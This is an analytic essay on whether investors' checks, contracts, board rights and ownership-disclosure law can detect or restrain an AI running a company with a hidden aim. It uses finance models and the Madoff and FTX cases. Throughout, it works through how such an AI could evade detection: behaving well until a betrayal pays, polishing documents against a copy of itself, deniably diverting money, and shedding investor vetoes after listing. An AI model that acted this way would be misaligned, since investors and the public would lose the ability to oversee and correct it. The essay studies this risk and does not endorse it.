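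Questionnaires have changed faster than contracts, although the best-documented ones are those that a fund's investors send to its managers. ILPA's *Due Diligence 2.0* (2021) contains a standard form that responds to those investors' growing interest in "alignment of interest", which in finance means that managers gain when their investors do. DiligenceVault, which sells software for handling such forms, says their AI sections have grown from a few questions to several pages. In Cambridge Associates' *2025 PI Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026), 80% of the managers reviewed used AI, but only 49% had a formal policy on it. The firm expects AI oversight to become a separate due diligence topic.

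Fund managers could easily pass such questions on to the companies they back, and adding one about an AI manager's aims would take almost no effort. Deciding what to accept as an answer would be harder, because neither a statement from the AI nor a sincere one from its owner is enough.

### When AI reads the documents

Investors also use AI for these checks. In 2025, Hellmann and colleagues interviewed 30 people at venture capital firms that use it heavily. Language models there read pitch decks, call transcripts, financial models and the contents of data rooms, the online folders where companies share confidential papers with investors. One firm's system processes about a thousand companies a week and forwards a few dozen. People still make the final decision, partly because the funds' own investors insist on it. Dealmakers who buy whole companies also seem to see a need for human judgment.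 PE Professional's *Would You Let AI Buy a Company?* (2026), reporting on a survey by the software firm Datasite, lists assessing "trust and intent" among the human skills that are becoming more valuable.

The tools are best at checks that a sound company would mostly pass. Baker Donelson's *The Deal Team's New Colleague* describes software that searches every contract for awkward clauses, reconciles financial anomalies and identifies unusual promises, in hours rather than weeks. Such software would be more likely to catch an AI that kept records as carelessly as the agent in Fortune's test, which makes the argument's second premise harder to satisfy, but it does not give investors a new way to discover the AI's aims.

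AI has not made due diligence quick. ION Analytics' *Best Practices in M&A Due Diligence 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 150 senior executives at American investment banks, reports that timelines are getting longer and more complex. Some of the extra time may go on checking the AI tools' work, which Deloitte's *M&A Generative AI Study* describes as essential because users can't easily see how the tools reach their results.

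Baker Donelson notes that some data rooms now show sellers, in real time, which documents a buyer is focusing on. An AI-run business could use this to prepare answers before the investor asks. Lyzr's fundraising agent already collected similar information from its pitch slides.

Hellmann and colleagues expect investors' AI capabilities to converge, because the tools rely mostly on the same widely available information. If investors and companies also buy from the same few developers, the same model may write a company's documents and review them for the investor. The company's AI could then test its documents on another copy of itself and revise them until that copy flagged no problems. An honest company might do the same to save time, so evidence of this practice would be little proof of dishonesty.

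Using the same model as the company creates two further problems for the investor. The investor's copy may overlook whatever the company's copy overlooked, so its approval adds less than an independent reader's would. And if the hidden aim came from the model's training, both copies might have it. The investor's copy could then leave something out of its summary without the two exchanging a message, and the effect would be much the same as that of the colluding auditors in Christiano's story. If the aim came instead from instructions or memories that the company's AI picked up later, the investor's copy would probably not share it.

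An investor can reduce these risks by using a model from another developer and by having people read some of the original documents. A different model may still have learned similar habits from similar training data. An investor that uses the same model that runs the company can at least test its own copy without asking permission, although that copy would lack the instructions and memories that the company's copy works with.

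## Why real profits tell investors little about hidden aims

Due diligence removes many bad companies from an investor's list, but whether it removes those with hidden aims depends on how often they pass compared with honest companies.

### What a clean result is worth

The likelihood ratio expresses that comparison as a number. An investor multiplies the odds before a check by this ratio to get the odds after it.

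Suppose 1,000 ventures are looking for money. Of these, 100 are frauds, 20 are sound businesses with a hidden aim, and 880 are sound and honest. The investor's checks pass 5% of the frauds. They pass only 30% of the sound businesses, with or without a hidden aim, because many are too small, too expensive or too risky for the investor.

| Kind of venture | Number | Pass rate | Number that pass | Share before | Share after |
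|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 | 5% | 5 | 10% | 1.8% |
| Sound, hidden aim | 20 | 30% | 6 | 2% | 2.2% |
| Sound, honest | 880 | 30% | 264 | 88% | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | | 275 | 100% | 100% |

The checks work well against fraud. The odds that a venture is a fraud start at 1 to 9, and since frauds pass a sixth as often as other ventures, the odds fall to 1 to 54 among those that pass. But among the sound businesses, there is one with a hidden aim for every 44 honest ones both before and after the checks, because the two kinds pass at the same rate. The share of businesses with hidden aims in the whole pool rises slightly, only because the checks remove most of the frauds.

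The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how common hidden aims are. The 30% is roughly realistic, though, because the firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed offer terms to about a third of the companies they take through formal due diligence.

A ratio of 1 may even be too generous to the investor. An AI that badly wants outside money could prepare better than an honest founder, for instance by revising its documents until a copy of itself finds nothing to question. If 60% of the hidden-aim companies pass, they make up 12 of the 281 successful ventures, or 4.3%. A clean result is then weak evidence for a hidden aim. The investor could not notice this, because the six extra companies would look like good luck.

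More years of profit don't help if each year has a ratio of 1, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Repeated checks can help with fraud, though, if they rely on different evidence. A second check as good as the one in the example would then cut the odds of fraud from 1 in 54 to 1 in 324.

### Why outsiders can catch a fraud

False accounts describe things that did not happen, and other people keep records of what did. A company that invents revenue needs a bank balance to match, and the bank has a record of the real one. Investors can try to contact invented customers and find that they don't exist. A factory can't make more goods than its electricity and raw materials allow. A fraudster can forge some of this evidence but rarely controls all of it, so an investor who checks sources outside the company has a fair chance of finding a contradiction.

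Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, told clients that he was buying shares and options for them, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008. It responded with two investigations and three examinations, according to its inspector general's *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), but never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

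That check would have been easy because the Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps central records of shareholdings in the United States. In 1992 SEC staff looked at DTC records, but they got them from Madoff. In a later examination they drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but didn't send it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Madoff expected the check to expose him. According to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*, he gave the SEC his DTC account number in 2006 and assumed that somebody would call on Monday morning.

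Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* compares a January 2005 statement for one client fund, which listed $2.5 billion of shares in large American companies, with DTC's records, which showed that Madoff held less than $18 million. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how consultants repeated parts of the examinations with outside data and showed that this data would have uncovered the fraud. The original examiners had not contacted Madoff's clients either, and one team feared legal liability if it contacted them.

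Some private investors reached the right conclusion about Madoff without any power to demand documents. As Kotz recounts, several didn't believe he could trade options in such volumes when nobody seemed to be on the other side of the trades. Others took comfort from the SEC's examinations, which Madoff mentioned whenever a client hesitated. Passing those examinations was very little evidence of honesty, because the SEC had skipped the one step that would have distinguished him from an honest broker, but investors treated the result as if that step had been done.

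Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, asked the right question about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but it asked the wrong people. It invested $275 million in FTX and its American affiliate after about eight months of due diligence, nearly three times as long as the average venture deal takes to close. Temasek's *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022) lists the checks. Audited accounts showed a profit, and FTX was on course to earn more than $350 million in 2021. Outside lawyers reviewed its licences and compliance, specialists reviewed its cybersecurity, and Temasek interviewed employees, people in the industry and other investors.

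Temasek also asked how separate FTX was from Alameda, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX gave contractually binding confirmations. In November 2022, as FTX sought bankruptcy protection, Temasek wrote off its entire investment. Temasek's *Our Chairman's Statement on FTX Internal Review* refers to fraud that FTX hid from its investors and that key executives have since admitted.

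A binding confirmation gives the investor grounds to sue, but it isn't independent evidence, and a lawsuit is worth little if the defendant is bankrupt. A better test would have compared what FTX owed its customers with the cash and coins it held, though Temasek argues that nobody does a controlling buyer's due diligence for a stake of about 1%. Temasek also took FTX's readiness to answer questions as a sign that the company wanted to do business properly, but a fraudulent company has at least as much reason to seem helpful as an honest one.

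The misconduct Temasek describes involved customers' assets, not the profit figure, so an audited profit did not rule out even ordinary theft. Still, a determined outsider can measure how much money is missing, because the shortfall already exists.

### Why the same checks fail when the accounts are true

Suppose an investor worried about a Madoff-style fraud telephones an AI-run company's bank, its ten largest customers and its cloud provider. The bank confirms that the money is in the account, the customers say they like the product, and the cloud provider confirms the bill. Each answer rightly lowers the odds of fraud, but would be the same whether or not the company had a hidden aim.

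A fraud involves a false statement about something that has already happened. A patient AI's hidden aim mostly concerns what it will do later, so no outside party, such as the Depository Trust Company, has a record of it that investors could check. Examining the AI itself might uncover something, but that is a different kind of check from confirming the accounts.

Suspiciously high profits would not reveal a hidden aim either. The SEC's examiners were surprised to find that Madoff's secretive fund business made far more money than his well-known trading firm, but none of them treated this as a reason to worry. A more alert examiner would have asked for proof of the trades, and Madoff had none. A sound AI-run business with surprising profits could immediately prove they were real. The examiner would then correctly conclude that the company was not a fraud and close the file.

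### Enemies who behave like friends

Sobel's economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a general version of this problem, in which a person must repeatedly decide whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. The other party may be a friend, who wants what the person wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Because only actions can demonstrate reliability, an enemy has a reason to be useful and accurate while little is at stake, so that the person still trusts them when the stakes are high enough to justify a betrayal.

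*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a related numerical example. A board fills a post in each of five rounds. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more capable one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board likes and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its preferences. In a single round he is worth only 1/3 on average, so the board hires the safe candidate.

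Over five rounds, the board hires the more capable candidate because it knows that he has a reason to behave even if he is hostile. A hostile candidate gets 3 points for following his own policy in the post, 2 for following the board's, and only 1 for following his own without the post. If he departs from the board's policy even once, he reveals himself and loses the job. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe, he follows the board's policy for three rounds, tosses a coin to choose between the two policies in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth if the board still employs him.

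After each round of good behaviour the board revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the board's belief that the candidate is reliable, and q is the chance that a hostile candidate would have behaved well in that round. A reliable candidate always behaves well, so q is also the likelihood ratio. In the first three rounds q is 1, so the board learns nothing from good behaviour and its belief stays at one third. In the fourth round q is a half, so good behaviour is evidence of reliability and the belief rises to a half.

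The board doesn't mind, because it gets 1 point instead of 0.5 in each of those early rounds. Investors who collect good returns from a company have a similar reason not to ask what its controller wants. Salonen and Wiberg add that an attractive post can keep a hostile but effective person quiet for a very long time. For an AI, the equivalent would be a business that served its aim well enough each year that the AI never had reason to turn on its investors.

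However, the board, unlike investors, knows what a hostile candidate would gain from each choice and which round is the last, so it can become cautious near the end.

Rewarding good behaviour has two effects, which Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, calls discipline and sorting. In his model, a biased adviser who cares about her reputation gives less biased advice (discipline), and the listener may learn which kind of adviser he has (sorting). One effect can weaken the other. If investors' checks were strict enough to make every AI with a hidden aim run its company honestly, the companies would be excellent, but investors couldn't tell which ones were run by AIs with hidden aims.

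A misaligned AI need not be as extreme as Sobel's enemy. It might have nothing against its investors and merely want something else. This makes the honest period easier for the AI, since serving investors well doesn't damage its own aim. The theory also doesn't require some people to be honest by nature. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), every seller is tempted to cut effort once a buyer trusts her, and sellers differ only in how burdensome they find effort. Buyers keep trusting as long as they think high effort is likely enough. An investor who sees a 2.2% chance of a hidden aim would probably invest for the same reason.

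### When betrayal pays

A simple rule shows how the stakes enter. Suppose that running the company honestly gives the AI 10 units of benefit a year, measured by whatever it cares about. Its discount factor is 0.9, which means that a benefit next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same benefit now. If the arrangement continues indefinitely, honesty is worth

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100

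Suppose the AI can seize the company's resources once and gets nothing afterwards. Taking 60 units would leave it worse off than continuing to behave well, but taking 150 would leave it better off. An investor who knew the AI only while it could take 60 would have seen perfect conduct, even though the AI was certain to seize the resources once it could take 150.

The threshold depends on the AI's circumstances. If a seizure worth 150 would fail half the time and leave the AI with nothing, its expected value is 75, and honesty is again the better choice. Fear of replacement makes betrayal more attractive. A 20% chance each year that the owners will switch to another model reduces the effective discount factor to 0.72 and the value of honesty to about 36, so taking 60 now is worth more. Owners who often replace their AI might therefore provoke a betrayal sooner, though they would have less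 to lose at that point.

Growth gives the AI a reason to wait. Suppose the amount it could take is 150 today and grows by 5% a year. If it waits one year, it gets 10 units of ordinary benefit plus 157.5 multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9, a total of 151.75, which is slightly more than 150. At that growth rate, the AI does best to wait until it can take about 182. If the amount grows by more than about 11% a year, waiting another year is always better. So a patient AI has the most reason to behave in the fast-growing companies that investors like most.

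A cautious investor might start with a small sum and add to it as trust builds. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found a similar pattern in a model of repeated communication, where the stakes increase over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. Starting small limits the early losses. But good conduct with a small sum rules out only an AI that would misbehave with a small sum, and the AI in the calculation above would behave well at that stage.

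### Would diversion show up in the profits?

A good objection is that profits are informative about hidden aims. Diversion lowers profit, as in Pinter's model, so an AI that spends company resources on its own aim should earn less than an honest rival.

Real profits are informative about impatient AIs. If 10 of the 20 ventures with hidden aims divert resources from the start, their results suffer, and only 10% of them pass the checks instead of 30%. One impatient venture and three patient ones then pass. Screening for profit has reduced the share of ventures with hidden aims from 2% to about 1.5% (4 of the 273 that pass), but most of those 4 are run by AIs that can wait.

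Waiting is the simplest way for an AI to avoid the loss, but it requires a long-term aim that survives retraining, new instructions and any changes the system makes to itself. The AI must also expect to still be in charge when the time comes to act. An AI that doubts any of this should start spending early, and then the objection applies in full. Nobody has shown that an AI can hold an aim through years of running a real company without acting on it.

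An AI might also be good enough at business to make up for the money it diverts. If an honest rival earns 100 and the AI could earn 130, it can divert 20, report 110 and still look like the better investment. This works only if investors compare it with weaker rivals. Another company that used the same model honestly in a similar market would earn 130, and somebody might ask about the difference. Such comparisons may become possible because developers sell the same model to many customers. They would fail if the aim came from the model's training and every copy diverted a similar amount, because the lower profit would look normal for that model.

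Small diversions are also hard to see because profits vary for many other reasons. Suppose diversion lowers a company's return by 2 percentage points a year, while luck moves it up or down by about 10 points. Even an investor who knew what an honest company would earn on average would need about 100 years of results from that company before the gap was twice the statistical error. Someone with the accounts of 100 similar companies that all diverted the same amount could detect the diversion within a year, if luck affected each company separately.

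Research on dishonest financial advice supports the same conclusion. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information. Because even an honest adviser is then sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without anyone being sure. In a financial-market experiment, the economist Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors found that people who could choose between lies replaced detectable ones with deniable ones. An AI could do something similar by slightly overpaying for computing power, or by running research projects that had a plausible commercial purpose. It would have to label this spending correctly in its accounts, because an ordinary fraud check could catch a false entry.

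Finally, growth may serve both the company and the hidden aim, so the AI may not need to divert anything. An AI that wanted more computing power could run a cloud business and build data centres that its customers helped pay for. Its investors would approve each purchase on commercial grounds. This assumes that both purposes call for the same spending, which is more plausible if the aim requires computers, staff or influence than if it requires something no customer would buy. It also assumes that investors are content to leave their money in the business. If they want a dividend or a sale of the company, the AI has to give up resources or control it would rather keep. It could argue for reinvesting instead, as many ambitious founders do, and investors may well agree if the company is growing quickly.

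## What control investors keep, and how success weakens it

Investors may be able to limit what an AI does with the company's money even if they know nothing about its aim. The argument's fourth premise is that investors use such powers mainly against companies that disappoint them. They do this partly out of habit and partly because, under their contracts, some of the powers end when a company does well.

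### What each right could stop

Investors' control depends mostly on their seats on the board. According to *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025), directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve large budget items, borrowing, new shares and any sale of the company. Investors with a majority of seats could refuse to pay for a data centre or replace the AI, while investors with one seat out of three can question decisions but be outvoted. After a vote to remove the AI, somebody would still have to cut off its access to the bank accounts and software it uses.

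Shareholders vote on fewer matters, which vary by company but can include the election of directors, large acquisitions and sales of assets. These votes might stop an AI from buying a chip maker, but they wouldn't stop it from renting chips by the month.

Investors without a majority usually negotiate vetoes, which lawyers call protective provisions. A veto over new shares stops the AI from giving a block of votes to an ally. A veto over debt stops it from borrowing against the business for another purpose, and a veto over acquisitions stops it from buying a company it needs only for its hidden aim. A clause in Law Insider's *Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval* forbids a company to lend to or own shares in another company without the approval of the investors' directors. That would block a simple way of moving money out of the investors' sight.

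Vetoes on dealings with insiders fit an AI less well. Another version of the same clause requires unanimous board approval before the company hires an employee's relative. An AI's closest equivalent to a relative is another copy of the same model, which the company would probably pay for as ordinary software.

Vetoes can also have gaps. Business Law Today describes how Juniper wanted to raise $50 million by creating a new class of shares, but an existing investor, Benchmark, could block the necessary change to its charter. Juniper instead merged a subsidiary into itself and rewrote the charter through the merger. The charter of a company preparing for a 2020 stock-market listing, available on the filings site CapEdge, closes that gap by covering changes made "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". An AI that reads contracts well might find other gaps. Even a veto with no gaps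 only lets investors block actions, and Ewens and Malenko point out that investors need control of the board to start something themselves, such as a sale or a dismissal.

Information rights do not directly stop a company from doing anything. The NVCA's model investors' rights agreement (2024) entitles investors to certain information from the company, which in practice is usually regular accounts. An investor who reads the accounts can question a large computing bill before it grows much larger.

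Lenders rely on covenants, promises in the loan agreement to, for example, keep debt below a multiple of earnings or not pay cash out to shareholders. If the company breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment. Covenants could stop an AI from draining the company's assets while the loan lasts, but a company with plenty of cash can often end them by repaying the loan.

The rights most dangerous to a patient AI are those that allow investors to take their money out. Some contracts let investors make the company buy back their shares after a few years, or force a sale of the whole business. The AI would then lose either the cash it had accumulated or the company itself.

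### Why control passes to investors after bad results

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published the standard explanation in 1992. Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001) describes their model, in which an entrepreneur with an idea needs money from an investor. The two cannot foresee every decision a contract would have to cover, but they can agree in advance on who will decide.

The company produces cash, V, and a private benefit, B, which only the entrepreneur enjoys. B might be pride in the work or a better reputation. If the entrepreneur owns a fraction θ of the cash, the two of them want to maximise different things:

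Entrepreneur: B + θV

Investor: (1 − θ)V

The best outcome for the two together maximises B + V. Suppose the entrepreneur owns 10% of the cash and gets a private benefit of $100 from keeping the company open, while closing it would save $200. Closing is better overall, because $200 is more than $100. The investor would close it and gain $180. The entrepreneur would keep it open, because closing would gain him only $20 and he would lose his $100 private benefit.

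If closing saves only $80, the company should stay open. In this case the entrepreneur keeps it open, but the investor closes it to save $72.

When the entrepreneur wrongly wants to stay open, bargaining can correct the mistake, because the investor can pay him between $80 and $180 to close. But when the investor wrongly wants to close, the entrepreneur has no money to pay her to keep the business open. The contract should therefore give the investor control when pursuing cash alone leads to roughly the right decision, and give the entrepreneur control when pursuing cash alone would destroy too much private benefit. The parties divide control so that the investor can expect to recover her money.

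*Financial Contracting*, Goldstein's lecture notes on the same model, has an example closer to an AI-run business. The entrepreneur always wants to expand, the investor never does, and expansion is worthwhile only in good times. The efficient contract gives the investor control in bad times and the entrepreneur control in good ones. Under that contract, an AI that wanted growth for a hidden reason would be free to expand when it had the most money to spend.

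The theory doesn't require this pattern. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment published under the original paper's title, shows that the main result about shifting control needs an additional condition. Hart also gives a case that would reverse the pattern. A creative founder may be the wrong person to run a company once it is large, and investors should then take over after good results. He suggests that contracts don't work this way because a founder who expected to lose the company by succeeding would have little reason to try, and might even waste money to make a good year look bad. An AI that valued control would have the same incentive, so investors can't solve the problem simply by taking control of profitable companies. In a later model by Yerramilli (2011), managers also keep control only after good performance.

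### Harm that the theory leaves out

Anything the manager enjoys counts as a gain in the sum B + V. Hart mentions some unpleasant private benefits, such as giving jobs to incompetent relatives or diverting cash to the manager's other firms. These cost the company money, so they also reduce V. Neither term includes harm to anyone outside the company.

Suppose an AI's project is worth 100 to the AI, costs the company 80 and does 500 of damage to other people. The model leaves out that damage, so by its standard letting the AI go ahead is better by 20. With the damage included, the result is a loss of 480. Bargaining doesn't help, because neither the AI nor the investor bears the damage. The omission matters little for Aghion and Bolton's purpose, which was to explain contracts between two parties. But a contract can be efficient for an investor and still leave a dangerous AI in charge.

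Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act for it, has a related limit. It measures "agency rents", meaning what an agent receives beyond the minimum that would persuade it to do the job. It does not cover what the agent later does with those rents, such as what a manager buys with a bonus. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's account of AI risk implied far larger rents than this literature supports. Christiano replied that the rents could be of normal size. He worried that AIs would become rich through them and might later come into conflict with people.

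So an AI could be a cheap and excellent manager by this measure and still be saving up resources to do something terrible. The theory is relevant to how quickly it could save, because rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when several agents compete for it. Since developers can copy AI systems cheaply, competition might be fierce and leave each AI with little. That is a real problem for the argument, but less so if the AI controls a company's whole budget and doesn't need to earn anything for itself.

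### What the contracts contain

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) compares the model with real contracts from 213 venture investments. It measures who had a claim on the cash and who could make decisions. "Bad results" here means outcomes that the contracts specify, such as missed targets or a failure to pay investors.

| Right | Investors | Founders | Others or neither |
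|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the cash, targets met | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| Board majority, normally | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Board majority, after bad results | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Majority of votes, targets met | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Majority of votes, targets missed | 69% | 12% | 19% |

Investors gain control when a company does badly, but they gain little control of the board. Only one of the 213 contracts made board control depend directly on financial results. About 19% made it depend on whether the company paid a dividend or bought back the investors' shares when due. A company with enough cash for these payments would never trigger such a clause, whatever its AI intended to do with the rest of its money.

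Some contracts tied control to the company's performance. One founder could veto any sale of the company for three years, provided the company reached at least 80% of the revenue and profit in its business plan. An AI that met those targets would also preserve the founder's veto. In another contract, the investors gained three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold.

Investors lose the most control when the company lists on the stock market. Venture capitalists usually hold preferred shares, which carry their special rights. In 95% of the financings, these shares turned automatically into ordinary ones if the company listed on good enough terms, typically at a price at least three times what the investors had paid. The investors kept their claim on the cash but gave up most of their control. Tripling their money over four years would mean a return of about 31%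 a year, so they were unlikely to object.

Kaplan and Strömberg never saw profit or sales alone trigger this conversion. So investors in a profitable company that stays private keep their vetoes, which counts against the argument's fourth premise.

Some of the surviving rights lose value, however. In 79% of the financings, investors could demand that the company buy back their shares, usually after about five years. Only about 13% of those contracts set the price at market value, and most of the others promised something closer to the original investment. An investor whose stake has grown tenfold would be foolish to sell it back for the original sum.

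The contracts date from 1986 to 1999, and Kaplan and Strömberg think the firms that supplied them were probably better than average. Less experienced investors may have obtained weaker terms.

### Who controls boards now

Ewens and Malenko studied the boards of 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017, and some of their findings count against the argument. After the first round of venture money, entrepreneurs controlled 48% of boards and investors controlled 20%. After the second, the most common arrangement was shared control, with an independent director holding the deciding vote. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards. An AI that kept raising outside capital to grow would probably end up with a board its investors controlled.

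An AI could avoid this by needing less money. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, many internet start-ups no longer had to buy their own hardware, and investors became less likely to control the boards of the companies that benefited most. More capital was also available to start-ups. Investors controlled the board after the second round in 60% of the companies first financed in 2003, but in only about 25% of those first financed in 2013. Profits should have a similar effect, because a company that can pay for its own growth can stop raising money after a round or two, or bargain harder over the next one.

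In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, each additional level of founder control, meaning keeping the chief executive's job or control of the board, was associated with a 17% to 22% lower valuation. If a founder raises $2 million at a valuation of $10 million before the new money, investors get about 17% of the company. If keeping control lowers the valuation to $8 million, they get 20%. An AI that cared more about control than wealth would presumably accept the smaller stake.

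According to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), the median founding team still owns about 56% of its company by the time of the seed round, usually the first substantial outside funding. Walker (2025), in *Only 1 in 5 Founding Teams Own 50 Percent After Series A*, finds that few teams still own half after the next major round, but warns that this doesn't put investors in control, because employees hold part of the rest through shares and options. According to Walker's *Who Owns What in a VC-Backed Startup at Every Stage*, the founders of the software company Klaviyo owned about 50% when it listed, while DocuSign's founder owned about 2%. Small early investors also seem to be losing board seats. Angel Capital Association's *Mitigating The Decline in Angel Board Representation* reports that the groups with seats have typically invested twice as much as those without.

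In an openly AI-run company, the two or three founders could also dismiss the AI, and they know it better than any investor does. Founder control helps the AI only if the founders are happy to leave it alone or are its nominees.

### Replacing a manager who succeeds

Investors traditionally replace managers after poor results, and Ewens and Malenko note that disputes over replacing a chief executive are particularly likely after bad news. But investors also replace managers for other reasons. In *Evidence on the Venture Capitalist Investment Process*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2002) found that in 43% of the investments whose memoranda they read, the investors expected to help recruit or change managers after investing. They cite research by Hellmann and Puri which found that venture-backed companies were more likely than others to hire an outside chief executive, and did so sooner.

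Investors in a growing company may decide that it needs a more experienced leader even if nothing has gone wrong, so an AI running a business can't count on success to keep its job. By the time Lew Cirne's software company, Wily Technology, had grown to 50 employees and raised two large rounds of funding, he had given up three of the five seats on its board.

Investors would be judging the AI's ability, so they would have little reason to replace it if it managed a large company as well as it had managed a small one. They might still replace it with a better model, which would accidentally end the hidden aim's influence on the company.

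### From the first round to a listing

Suppose two people own an online retailer that an AI runs, ignoring any shares for employees. In the first round, investors pay $4 million for 25% of it. In the second, a new group pays $10 million for 20%. At each stage, the retailer has the median board in Ewens and Malenko's data. It then earns enough to pay for its own growth and needs no third round. Some years later, it lists on the stock market at a value of $300 million, selling new shares that make up 10% of the company after the sale.

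| Stage | Founders' stake | Board | What investors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 75% | 2 founders, 1 investor | Veto certain transactions, see the accounts, ask for their money back after five years |
| Second round | 60% | 2 founders, 2 investors, 1 independent | Also outvote the founders if the independent director agrees |
| Profitable, still private | 60% | The same | The same on paper |
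| Listed | 54% | Chosen by shareholders' votes | Vote, read the published accounts, sell |

The investors keep all their formal rights while the company is private and profitable. But suppose the company is worth $200 million when the first investors become entitled to their $4 million back. Their stake, now 20%, is worth $40 million, so they won't ask for the $4 million. They can still block a loan to another company, and they can dismiss the AI if the independent director supports them.

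After the listing they can do neither. The shares sell for more than five times what the second group paid, well above the usual threshold for conversion, so the preferred shares become ordinary ones and the vetoes lapse. The founders have 54% of the votes and can normally choose the whole board. If they are content with the AI, nobody else can remove it. If they are its nominees, the AI controls the company securely and has $30 million in new money.

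The company could also have listed without raising money. The NVCA (2025) model agreement provides for a direct listing, in which shares begin trading without a bank organising a sale of new ones. This might be the easiest way for a profitable business that does not need cash to escape its investors' vetoes.

### Rights that survive success

The investors in this example could have delayed the listing. The charter on CapEdge gives some preferred shareholders a veto over the first public sale of shares, even on excellent terms. Investors who distrusted the AI could use such a veto to keep their other vetoes in force. That would be expensive, though, since a listing is one of the main ways venture capitalists turn their shares into money.

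Other protections survive the listing. Auditors still examine the accounts every year, and directors still have a legal duty to act in the company's interests, however good the results are. Ewens and Malenko cite studies showing that venture capitalists often remain active on the board after a company lists. But they also cite evidence that chief executives of listed companies gain power the longer they serve, so an AI that kept its job might face a weaker board each year.

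While a patient AI simply runs the business, it does nothing that these protections would catch. When it wants to spend company money on its own aim, it must ask the investors' directors for consent, disguise the spending as ordinary business, or break the rules. Each option carries some risk of exposure, and asking for consent would at least force the AI to describe the transaction to people who could refuse.

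But a veto is only a promise, so an AI that can make payments from the company's bank account by itself can send the money first and leave the investors to sue afterwards. A requirement that a human approve every large transfer would be harder to get around, and it would work equally well whether or not the business was doing well.

### Whether a satisfied investor would act

Suppose the investor with the $40 million stake thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI has a hidden aim and will eventually destroy the company's value. Her expected loss from keeping the AI is $2 million. Replacing it with a less able manager would reduce the company's value by 10%, costing her $4 million. She would rationally leave the AI in place unless she thought the chance was above 10%. Harm to anyone outside the company would not enter her calculation unless she cared about it for other reasons.

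Examining the AI would be cheaper than replacing it, but investors might still not do it. If an examination cost $500,000 and saved the company $2 million on average, the investor's 20% share of the benefit would be $400,000, less than she paid. A shareholder with 1% would gain only $20,000 and have even less reason to pay. Hart describes this as a free-rider problem, because a shareholder who improves the company's management bears the cost and shares the benefit with all the others. The investor could ask the company to pay, but she would need the board's support.

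Hart points out that an individual lender has a stronger incentive to act, because one who goes unpaid can keep the full benefit of recovering the debt. But a profitable company pays its lenders on time, so they have no default to act on.

A worried shareholder can also sell. This protects her but leaves the AI in charge and replaces a suspicious owner with one who probably knows less. If she told buyers about her doubts, they would offer less, so she has a reason to keep quiet. Venture funds have limited lives and need to sell eventually anyway, which gives them a respectable explanation for leaving.

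Contract studies mainly record what rights investors have, not how often they use them against a company that is doing well, so none of this proves that satisfied investors ignore their suspicions. Some evidence does suggest that good experience makes investors ask for less control in the first place. Kaplan and Strömberg found that founders who had already built a successful company kept more control over their next one. In Ewens and Malenko's data, independent directors were less likely to hold the deciding vote when an investor had backed the same founder or chief executive before, likely because people who work together repeatedly tend to agree and have less need for someone to settle disputes. An AI that had already made an investor rich could probably expect the same easier terms the second time, regardless of what it had been waiting to do.

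## What the law makes a company disclose about who controls it

Investors negotiate most of their rights, but the law requires a company to disclose some things regardless of its contracts. Many governments require companies to name the people who own or control them, mainly to help the police trace dirty money, and securities law forbids a company to mislead people who buy its shares. These rules could expose an AI that secretly directs a company, but they are much less likely to reveal an AI's goals, particularly if the company openly says that the AI is in charge.

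### Three steps to a human name

The international standard on beneficial ownership comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. It counts only human beings, so an AI can't be a beneficial owner however much control it has. Under the standard, a bank that takes on a company as a customer looks for the beneficial owner in three steps:

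1. Name any human who ultimately holds a controlling share, which many countries take to mean more than 25%.
2. If there is no such person, or if somebody else may really be in control, name any human who controls the company by other means, such as a contract or influence over a relative.
3. If that also fails, name the human in the most senior management position.

The two founders of the online retailer in the earlier example would each own 30% after the second round, so the bank would identify both of them at the first step. If a third round sold another 20% of the company, each founder's stake would fall to 24%. The bank would then identify nobody at the first step and would have to ask whether the founders still controlled the company together.

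The three kinds of AI-run business produce different answers.

| Case | Step 1: owners | Step 2: other control | Step 3: senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) People own it and openly let an AI run it | The real owners | Not needed | Not needed |
| (b) An AI directs it through nominees | The nominees, if they lie | Nobody, if they tell the truth | Probably one of the nominees |
| (c) It has no effective human owner | Nobody | Nobody | A human manager, if it has one |

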